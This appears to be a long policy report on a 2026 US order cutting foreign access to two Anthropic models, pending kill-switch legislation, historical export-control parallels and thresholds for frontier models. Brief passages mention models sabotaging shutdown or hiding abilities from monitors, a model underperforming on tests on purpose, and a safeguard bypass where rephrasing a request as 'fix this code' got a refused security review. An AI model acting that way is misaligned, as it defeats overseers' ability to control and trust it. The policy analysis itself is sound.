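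An order under this bill could cover every form of access the bank might want, because deployment includes giving a third party a model to use, modify or copy. "Internal use" would cover use by the developer's own French engineer. The secretary could therefore write an order that barred only foreigners, and the developer would again have to identify them.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals mainly with models that act against their makers' intentions. Its covered incidents are sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. Amazon's researchers found their bypass by testing Fable 5, so the finding alone would probably not have been a covered incident. The bill also applies only to companies that offer a model through a hosted service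 or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It might not cover a company that only handed over copies of the weights.

### How the June order would have gone under the FRONTIER Act

If the FRONTIER Act had been law, Lutnick could still have stopped access to Fable 5 on the same Friday, because a provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and takes effect when the developer receives it. But he would first have had to give Anthropic notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger left no time for these steps. His order would have had to describe the source of the risk, any fix that would remove it and the conditions for lifting the order. Congress would have received a copy within three days. In June, Anthropic and members of Congress had to ask for much of this information.

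Anthropic could then have requested a hearing, where the department would have had to share the information it relied on and show adequate evidence for the order. Lutnick could have chosen the hearing officer. No court could have reviewed the provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The real controls lasted 18 days, so an order of the same length could have begun and ended without a judge examining it.

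To keep the restrictions beyond 45 days, the secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding. The department would have to publish the finding, with redactions where necessary. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. A court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

The bill is weakest on published standards. If the department has published methods for judging a risk, the secretary must apply them before making the finding for a final order, but the bill does not require the department to publish any. Without them, a developer would know the procedure and how large a disaster must be to count, but not which test results would lead officials to expect such a disaster.

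Both bills were still in committee when trackers last listed them: the AI Kill Switch Act in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, and the FRONTIER Act in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Lieu said in August that his bill needed to pass this year. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Conner calls both bills "early attempts".

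### What a public rule would change

Developers would gain time to prepare. Rasser expects a 30-day review to run largely alongside the safety testing that developers already do, so it would add more paperwork than delay. He argues that the burden of a scheduled review is predictable, while a sudden shutdown can cut off every customer mid-task. The bank could also plan for a review by keeping its old software running until the new model passed. This benefit depends on reviewers meeting their deadlines, and officials who review export licenses can easily pause theirs.

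Conner gives two examples of what could happen without public rules. An administration could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. Or a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Written findings would make either decision harder to hide, and a deadline would limit the damage. Judges may still defer to the government on national security, and courts have already reached different results on the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic.

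Foreign customers have been nervous since June. Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. Rasser believes a transparent process under court supervision would restore allies' confidence, and that passing an American review could help sell a model abroad. He points to FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies the security of cloud services and helped speed their adoption by government agencies.

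The comparison is limited because a FedRAMP certificate assures buyers that a service is safe to use, whereas the Paris bank is more worried that the US government will cut it off. The FRONTIER Act would help the bank a little, because a provisional order could last no more than 45 days and the bank could read any final order. But only the developer could ask for a hearing or apply to have the order lifted, and a clearer process would not necessarily make a cutoff less likely.

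### Delay and evasion

Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a system as capable as a country of geniuses. As of July, lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Passing a law would not be enough by itself either. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write rules for licensing independent evaluators, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire one. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, assessments by these evaluators might not be compulsory until about the middle of 2028. Anthropic concedes that a mature industry of independent evaluators does not yet exist. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework has a similar problem. The Institute for Security and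 Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the duties it lists have to be carried out in sequence and depend on prerequisites it does not state.

The secretary could, however, use the emergency power without waiting for those rules. So although delay makes a working review system unlikely soon, it gives little reason to think that a law would make officials slower in an emergency.

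Published thresholds can also show developers how to keep their models outside the law's scope. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise that number but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a developer might build an equally dangerous model below the threshold. Anthropic proposes a threshold one-tenth as high and suggests eventually adding another based on what models can do. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials update its definitions every year, which would make evasion harder but the rules less predictable.

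A fixed list of tests has its own drawbacks. Amodei says Anthropic found with its safety policy that requirements of little value can take up nearly all the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left off the list. A developer could also train a model to do well on a published test. Officials could reduce that problem by publishing the standard but keeping the test questions secret. This would be consistent with the June executive order, which already directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks.

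A review tied to release may miss some models. The policy researcher Helen Toner points out that developers' staff could misuse unreleased models, or the models could leak to adversaries. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she suggests assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this for the largest developers. Their evaluators would have to report at least every six months and consider internal use as well as releases.

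### Capture and commercial interest

A licensing office may end up serving the companies it oversees. Large developers can send lawyers to every meeting, hire former officials and argue for tests that suit their own models. Rasser replies that the current system is already open to this kind of influence, because a private report from one company to a cabinet secretary set off the June shutdown. He would give the agency's leaders fixed terms, fund the agency from the federal budget rather than industry fees, restrict the jobs its staff can take after they leave and require Congress to renew its mandate periodically.

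He is right that informal access to officials is a form of influence, and his safeguards would make it easier to see. But he goes too far in claiming that a statutory agency would carry strictly less risk. Companies could lobby a permanent office year after year, and if they captured it, it could do more harm than a single phone call to an official.

It is hard to choose evaluators in a way that keeps them independent of the industry. Rasser wants several accredited evaluators to compete, so that no single one becomes too close to it. Anthropic warns that developers may then choose the most lenient one, and suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose its own evaluator from those with a licence. The evaluator would have to be independent of the industry and could lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected.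 However, it would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic already tests its models for catastrophic risks and publishes the results, so the rules would cost it less than a competitor with no testing in place. It was also in a dispute with the Pentagon when Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism. OpenAI, which published its own blueprint, would likewise prefer rules it finds acceptable.

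Anthropic's proposal would exempt any developer with no more than $500 million in annual AI revenue and no more than $1 billion in annual research spending, and Anthropic would be among the first companies covered. These terms do not look like an attempt to crush small competitors, though the cost would be a greater burden for a company just above the limits than for Anthropic.

Industry influence may matter more in deciding which bills pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. If Congress follows the same pattern, a federal statute may mostly require what companies already do.

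### Making an emergency power permanent

A power that Congress creates for rare emergencies may become routine. Neither bill sets an end date for the power itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could renew a final order any number of times, and orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would last until the department lifted them or a court struck them down. Rasser's requirement that Congress renew the agency's mandate and Conner's congressional override would both help.

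Supporters can answer that the power already exists in practice, as the June order showed, and that a law could limit it as well as confirm it. The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit it by making the act's own procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any order issued outside that procedure.

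However, the rule applies only to orders issued wholly or substantially on that ground. Lutnick's letter in June cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could send the same letter and deny that it concerned catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to persuade a judge that the stated reason was not the real one. Conner's conditions would close this gap because they would apply to export-control letters too.

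## The case against restricting foreign access to AI models

Critics of the June order include people who want strict rules for AI and people who want very few. Most accept that a powerful model can be dangerous but doubt that keeping foreigners away from American models makes the United States safer.

### What the critics object to

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading by refusing to share it. Alvin Graylin works on AI policy at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser is a former official of the Senate intelligence committee. They would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. Their example is China, where every AI service for the public must pass a security assessment before launch. More than 700 generative models had completed the required filing by the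 end of 2025, so a review before release need not stop an industry from moving quickly. Graylin and Rosenwasser are therefore close to Amodei on testing, but they object to rules based on the customer's nationality.

Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. The law professor Théodore Christakis points out in *The Anthropic episode* that the June order denied the models to a French or British specialist protecting a power grid but did not address an American cybercriminal.

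The think tank R Street argues that every model has flaws that need patches, and that the weakness in Fable 5 is a matter of ordinary software maintenance, "not a national security crisis". Anthropic's new classifier gives that view some support, since it blocked Amazon's technique in nearly every case. But patching one bypass gives little indication of how soon somebody will find another. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that there is never a permanent, foolproof fix.

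Reinsch worries that overly strict controls cut off the revenue companies need to develop their next products, and that they encourage customers to buy elsewhere and other countries to build alternatives. But he also thinks that exporting as much as possible would put American technology in Chinese and Russian hands one way or another, and he sees no clearly better choice than trying to innovate faster.

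Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), is more concerned about the people who defend software. She notes that in Amazon's test, Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". A model that also refused the second request would be much less useful to defenders. Rostoum expects Chinese models with fewer safeguards to match Fable 5 within months, and an American order cannot switch those models off.

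The critics' arguments about defenders and substitutes are in tension. If GPT-5.5 and other models could find the same flaws, as R Street says, defenders could have used those models during the shutdown. The loss was probably more serious for users of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says no other model could match. Rostoum doesn't estimate how many repairs the shutdown delayed.

### From a lost account to lost influence

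The broader argument is that a cutoff eventually weakens the country that orders it. If the Paris bank had been using Fable 5 to check its payment software on 12 June, its account would have stopped working overnight, and its managers would have learned that an American official can end the service even when neither the bank nor France has done anything wrong.

When the bank next chooses a model, it asks who could switch it off. It may pick a weaker model from the French developer Mistral, or run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. The American developer loses the bank's fees and can no longer see what the bank's staff ask. If many customers do the same, later American threats to withhold models will carry less weight, and fewer people will use models with American safeguards and monitoring.

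Foreign leaders' statements that week provide plenty of evidence for the first step, from lost access to distrust. The last step rests mostly on reasoning. Developers can no longer see what customers do after they leave, but nobody can yet measure how much influence the United States has lost. Evidence matters most for the middle step, from distrust to substitution.

Graylin and Rosenwasser cite usage data from OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers send requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of this large shift must have come before an order that was less than three weeks old when they wrote. The models' low price is another explanation. The figures show that substitutes exist and that developers will use them, which the argument requires, but they don't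 show that American controls drove customers away.

Graylin and Rosenwasser's other examples have the same problem. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call these launches responses to American policy. But Z.ai could not have trained a model in a day, so the order can have affected only the timing and the marketing. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had already built national models on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025.

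Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that limits on chip sales pushed China into building its own cheaper, self-sufficient industry. Yet they report that when Washington allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it because it wanted to create demand for Chinese chips. China evidently wanted self-sufficiency even when it could buy American chips, though the controls may have made that goal more urgent.

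### What governments and buyers abroad did

Politicians reacted within days. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the cutoff was the kind of thing that "can happen with overreliance on certain models" and that countries would be at fault only if they failed to diversify (Fortune, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a step toward making such cutoffs normal and urged Europe to build its own computing capacity and frontier research. In France, politicians from the far right to the far left said much the same.

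The most prominent decision came on 16 June, when France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, chose the French company ChapsVision to replace the American company Palantir as its supplier of data-analysis software. The prime minister said France could not depend on partners able to "turn off the tap" of access to AI (Molle, 2026, *DGSI drops Palantir for French firm, says Sébastien Lecornu*). He also announced €655 million of investment in AI and a single chatbot for all government services.

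The June order gave the French prime minister a timely argument for replacing Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency, but the purchase was already under way. The agency had been looking for a replacement since 2022, according to a parliamentary question by the French MP Aurélien Saintoul (2026). Kurrant's *After The Fable 5 Cutoff, DGSI Drops Palantir For France's ChapsVision* adds that Germany's domestic intelligence service had picked the same French supplier, ChapsVision, weeks earlier. Palantir said its contract remained fully in force, and the prime minister's office expected the change to take several years, according to Landauro's *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says*.

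Other European decisions had also begun earlier:

- On 19 June the European Commission chose a consortium to build an open-source frontier model in all 24 official EU languages, as announced in European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). It had opened the competition in February, according to European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026).
- In April the European Commission (2026) had awarded four contracts for "sovereign" cloud services. One of the winning groups uses Mistral, along with a joint venture between the French company Thales and Google Cloud.
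- Mistral closed a €3 billion funding round in September, as Deutscher (2026), in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*, reported. On 12 June, hours before the order, Dina (2026), in *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation*, had already put the sum under discussion at about €3 billion.

Mistral tried to benefit from the order. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, thanked Anthropic and the US government for showing why his company was in such an interesting position, but conceded that it did not yet have the best language models, The Next Web reported. A buyer worried about cutoffs therefore has to accept a weaker product, at least for now. Szczepanski (2026) is blunter in *Fable 5*, arguing that Europe has plenty of plans and speeches but lacks the technology to be independent of decisions made elsewhere.

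European leaders also kept asking for the American models. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist", according to WGAU. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that he planned to push for European access at the G7 summit that week. Many governments seem to want both the best American AI and an alternative to it.

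On this evidence, the order strengthened an existing European policy and had little separate effect on purchases in the first six months. But government procurement is slow. Existing contracts have to expire and new systems have to work before governments can switch, so a loss of trust in June 2026 might not reduce sales until 2028 or later.

### The programme to sell American AI

The Commerce Department both restricts and promotes AI exports. Its International Trade Administration runs the American AI Exports Program under Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The under secretary for international trade said in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (March 2026) that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies".

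The programme asks groups of American companies to assemble complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Officials offer the approved packages to foreign governments and companies. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by early July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). A department official said this was three times the number expected, according to IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

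In November Commerce approved the first 33 packages under a new name, the American SI (“super intelligence”) Exports Program. Approved groups get help from US diplomats, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without offering a complete package.

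A week after those approvals, the department announced an agreement that would allow the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The agreement counts against the claim that the June order made American AI unsellable, but it is weaker evidence about models, because a customer with chips in its own data centre can run any model, including a Chinese one. The 78 applications are even weaker evidence of foreign trust, since they came from American sellers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, the day before the order, that the programme might simply approve deals companies would have made anyway.

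R Street argues that arbitrary controls undermine this sales effort. A foreign ministry that buys a full package does risk losing access to the model, because another office of the Commerce Department could cut it off by letter. Commerce sent mixed signals about chips as well. In the same week that it approved the packages, its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau saw a higher risk of diversion. Chips for American-owned companies there were exempt if the companies met reporting requirements.

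The government can promote AI exports while still reviewing them, which is the premise of the programme's offer of faster export reviews. But for the offer to reassure buyers, Commerce would have to tell them when it might withdraw an approval.

### Encryption controls in the 1990s

Reinsch lists encryption among the technologies where strict American controls encouraged foreign alternatives. For much of the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Americans could use it freely at home, but companies needed a licence to export it, and officials readily approved only products with short keys.

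A key is the secret number that unlocks an encrypted message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners a version with 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted by the foreign version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

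Strong encryption spread abroad despite American export controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years and dropped the case without charges. Because the controls did not restrict printed books, PGP's supporters later printed its source code, took the books to Europe and scanned the pages back into computers. A 1999 survey led by the computer scientist Lance Hoffman counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States.

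The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain users' keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. By then American companies were complaining about lost sales, online shopping needed strong encryption, and a majority of House members had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. An appeals court also ruled that some of the restrictions violated free-speech rights. In January 2000 Commerce allowed exports of encryption of any strength to most customers.

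The export controls on encryption left many people abroad with weak encryption for years, which presumably helped American intelligence agencies. But they also created a security hole for Americans that outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys.

The 2000 encryption rules still generally required companies to submit a product for a one-time technical review before exporting it, and still barred sales to embargoed countries. The history of encryption controls is therefore a good argument against trying to keep a widely available technology within one country, but a weaker argument against requiring security reviews.

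The comparison between encryption and AI is also limited because a capable programmer could write strong encryption software from published research on an ordinary computer, whereas training a frontier model takes vast computing power. Foreign substitutes for AI models should therefore take longer to appear, unless a developer publishes a comparable model's weights.

### The rule meant for spyware

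A later attempt to control hacking tools shows how a rule can unintentionally restrict defenders. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to restrict tools for "intrusion software" after reports showed governments using European spyware against journalists and dissidents. The controls covered systems for creating, delivering or operating software that gets past a device's defences, and technology for developing such software.

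Security researchers use some of the same technology to prove that a flaw exists. In May 2015 BIS published a draft rule that would have required a licence to send the controlled items to any country except Canada. It received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws across borders in emails, code reviews and instant messages.

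BIS did not adopt the draft. The United States went back to its Wassenaar partners, who agreed in 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyberattack response. BIS issued a narrower rule in 2021, eight years after the original agreement.

Spyware kept spreading in the meantime, partly because governments approved the sales. Italy gave the spyware maker Hacking Team a broad export licence and withdrew it only in 2016. Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member, licensed foreign sales of NSO Group's Pegasus. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations.

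With spyware, officials found it easier to name harmful companies than to define harmful code. AI models present the same difficulty, because a request to "fix this code" could come from an attacker or a bank. A review of the customer can tell them apart if the reviewer knows who the customer is. But the history of spyware also shows that a review achieves little if the government wants the sale to go ahead.

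### How supporters of review reply

Supporters of controls can answer that a hosted model differs from PGP because the developer can switch it off. No official could recall the copies of PGP already in Europe, but Anthropic ended access to Fable 5 in an evening. The history of encryption is therefore a better guide to open-weight models than to hosted ones. But foreign customers worry about this ability to switch a model off. The Paris bank has more reason to keep an alternative ready if Washington can reliably cut off its access.

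Governments could reduce that worry by exempting allies. At the G7 summit, leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models despite the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). This would have kept the models available to many of the defenders Rostoum and Christakis had in mind. It would not have removed the dependence, because Washington could also withdraw an exemption. Officials would also have had to check individual organisations, even in allied countries. Before the order, a South Korean company's suspected ties to China had alarmed them.

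Christakis gives the strongest reply to claims that the June order discredits security reviews in general. He thinks officials wanted the models offline for everyone and used export controls because no other legal tool would work as quickly. He argues that the order focused on foreigners because it relied on export controls, not because officials wanted to cut off Europe. The government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether, which supports his reading. He still criticises the secrecy, the 90-minute deadline and the failure to consult allies, and he wants far better procedures for the next emergency.

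R Street answers that a future administration could use the same power against any company it finds inconvenient, regardless of how the first case came about. That is a good reason to limit the power by law, as Conner and others propose, but it doesn't show that the government should never examine a foreign customer.

Much of the critics' case is about taking away a service people already rely on. A review before the Paris bank opened its account would avoid most of that disruption, unless officials could revoke approval at any time without giving a reason.

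## Which AI systems count as powerful enough

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by name, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A standing rule would also have to cover future models, so its drafters need a test that applies to any model. They could base it on the amount of computation used in training, the model's size, its capabilities, or how it compares with other models.

The United States currently has no test for deciding which models need a review before foreigners can use them. BIS wrote one in January 2025, the control-list entry ECCN 4E091, but never enforced it and has since removed it. Under Executive Order 14409, the government can designate a "covered frontier model", but the designation leads only to a voluntary review before release. China published draft tests in October 2026 that differ from both American ones.

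### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performed 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 8,000 years to do that many, and 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months.

BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on compute, the number of weights and the amount of training data. It also reported a general consensus that more compute is associated with better performance when the model's design stays the same.

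Compute has practical advantages for an export office. Developers set a "compute budget" before training starts, so they know months ahead whether a model will exceed the threshold. Training at this scale also takes thousands of advanced chips, which leaves evidence outside the company, such as hardware orders and payments to cloud providers. Under the 2025 rule, a cloud provider that helped a company from outside a list of close US partners train a model above the threshold was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an unofficial copy of the text.

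But outsiders can only estimate the total. A developer could classify its own model, and BIS would have needed the company's training records to find a mistake.

The larger problem is that two models with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do. BIS acknowledged this in the same document, writing that closed models were ahead of open ones partly because their developers had private techniques that got more ability out of the same computing resources. It promised to consider better measures as they became available.

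The threshold reflected which models the United States could still withhold, not the point at which models become dangerous. BIS wrote that models below 10²⁶ had already shown "concerning capabilities". It left them out because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so a control would have been ineffective.

For models above the threshold, BIS required a licence for every destination and would have presumed refusal for most of them. It made an exception for 18 close partners, including France. The Paris bank could have received a copy of the weights without a licence if it stored them under the security measures BIS specified. The bank would not have needed a licence for hosted access in any case.

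### How to count the operations

BIS included a formula in the entry's technical notes. When a simple model processes one piece of training data, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more per weight. Training therefore takes about six operations for every weight and every piece of data:

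compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short chunks of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads. The word "active" matters because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. These models, called mixtures of experts, contain many sub-networks and send each token to a few of them. The weights unused for that token add almost nothing to the count.

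A model that uses all of its 1 trillion parameters for every token and trains on 20 trillion tokens requires 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations, so ECCN 4E091 would have covered it. A mixture of experts with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, that trains on 30 trillion tokens requires 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁴. The second model is twice as large and trains on 50% more text, but it uses less than a tenth of the threshold compute.

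### Size

China's draft would cover the second model. It would restrict exports of AI models with 2 trillion parameters or more, according to the business publication Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

| | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Active parameters | 1 trillion | 50 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 30 trillion |
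| Training operations | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Over 10²⁶ operations? | Yes | No |
| At least 2 trillion parameters? | No | Yes |

Size is the easiest of the four properties to check for anyone who has the weights, because a short program can count the parameters. It also determines how much memory a customer needs to run the model. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, far more than a single chip can hold. But customers of a hosted model cannot see its size, and many developers keep it secret.

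Parameter count is a very poor measure of a model's ability. A model with 2 trillion parameters produces only gibberish before training, and months of training don't change its parameter count. A developer could stay below the threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and training it for longer. A size test alone would also miss the dense model in the table, which took 13 times as much compute as the other model.

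### China's draft list and the registration already in force

The size test comes from Announcement No. 48, which China's commerce and science ministries issued on 16 October 2026. The ministries propose to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to an existing catalogue of export-controlled technology. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the first part of the catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export under any circumstances, and the second lists those they may export only under restrictions set out in other laws.

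Some of the proposed entries don't depend on how powerful a model is. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and of AI agents (systems that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision) that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. A model trained on secret military records could therefore fall under the ban while a much more capable model did not. This makes sense if officials are worried about what a foreign buyer might extract from the weights.

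Other entries depend on what the technology does. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson gave two examples. China would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The second example describes what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. Almost any strong general-purpose model can find some vulnerabilities, so this entry could cover very many models unless the ministries set a measurable threshold. The spokesperson said most of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators.

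The ministries published the list as a draft and took comments on its scope, indicators and policies until 15 November. Two weeks before that deadline, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warned that the proposal could affect foreign companies' access to key technologies.

A separate duty to register applied from the day of the announcement. Anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register on a commerce ministry website, and the duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also applies to exports that had begun but were not complete. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), gives four situations that require registration:

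- A Chinese owner transfers the technology to someone abroad.
- A Chinese owner licenses it for use abroad.
- A foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of the technology's Chinese owner.
- The ministry tells a company to register in some other case.

A Chinese developer that licensed a listed model to the Paris bank would have to report the names of both parties, the country, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The announcement does not require anyone's approval before the export. The spokesperson said registration would help the ministry understand demand for these exports and guard against risks, so for now it mainly gives officials information they can use to draft the final rule.

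AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through an API. The American entry of 2025 does not cover such access either.

### Tested capability

Testing a model is the most direct way to find out whether it is dangerous. An examiner might give it 100 programs with hidden flaws and count how many it can break into. Executive Order 14409 relies on tests of this general kind.

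The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA designates each model after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building would qualify.

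The order's benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen would fall below it. The voluntary framework that the administration completed in August may be broader. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*) that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said it does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", so a developer cannot tell whether help with biology would count.

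The order also doesn't specify whether officials should test a model with its safeguards on or off, which was a major issue in the June dispute. If the NSA tested the model that underlies both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it would designate both. If it tested each product as customers receive it, it might designate only Mythos 5. Anyone who bypassed Fable 5's filters would then have an undesignated model with the same abilities as Mythos 5. Testing without safeguards is the safer way to decide which models to review. The strength of the safeguards can then affect which customers may use the model.

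Test results also tend to understate what a model can do. If an examiner gets the model to break into 20 of the 100 programs, a skilled attacker with more time and better prompts and tools might get it to break into 60. A developer could also train a model to underperform on the test, or change it afterward. In August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release, which should reduce the problem of changes after the test.

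Another drawback of test scores is that a developer can't get them until it has a model to test, whereas it knows its compute budget before training starts. By the time it has a score, it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars and promised the product to customers abroad.

Secrecy makes this uncertainty worse. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush administration, said nobody had a great understanding of "what will put their model in the penalty box". Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none to hide how the programme works. If the government published even the kinds of ability it tests for, developers would know whether to worry about biology as well as hacking.

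### Rank against other models

"State of the art" is a relative test because it depends on what other models can do. China's draft appears to use a relative test too. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the draft as aimed at top-ranked foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products run on. The American official who said in June that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos was also comparing models, though only against Mythos.

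Anyone can check a public ranking, unlike a compute total or a classified score. But rankings differ, since one may give more weight to mathematics and another to conversation, and developers can tune a model to do well on a popular one. A rule based on rankings would have to specify which ranking it uses and who runs it.

A model's rank can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a rule covers the three best models, and another company then releases a better one. The model that was in third place is no longer covered, although it can still find the same flaws in a bank's software. The rule would cover three models whether all ten leading models could help with a serious attack or none could.

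A test based on rank does suit one purpose, keeping a technical lead. A government that wants to stop rivals from copying its best work can restrict its newest models and stop restricting older ones. China's spokesperson said the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were outdated or no longer advanced. Under such a test, waiting a few months could serve the Paris bank as well as applying for permission.

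ECCN 4E091 also contained a relative test based on open-weight models. BIS would not control a closed model if training it had taken less compute than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model using the most efficient published methods. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal or divert a closed model when a better one was free to download.

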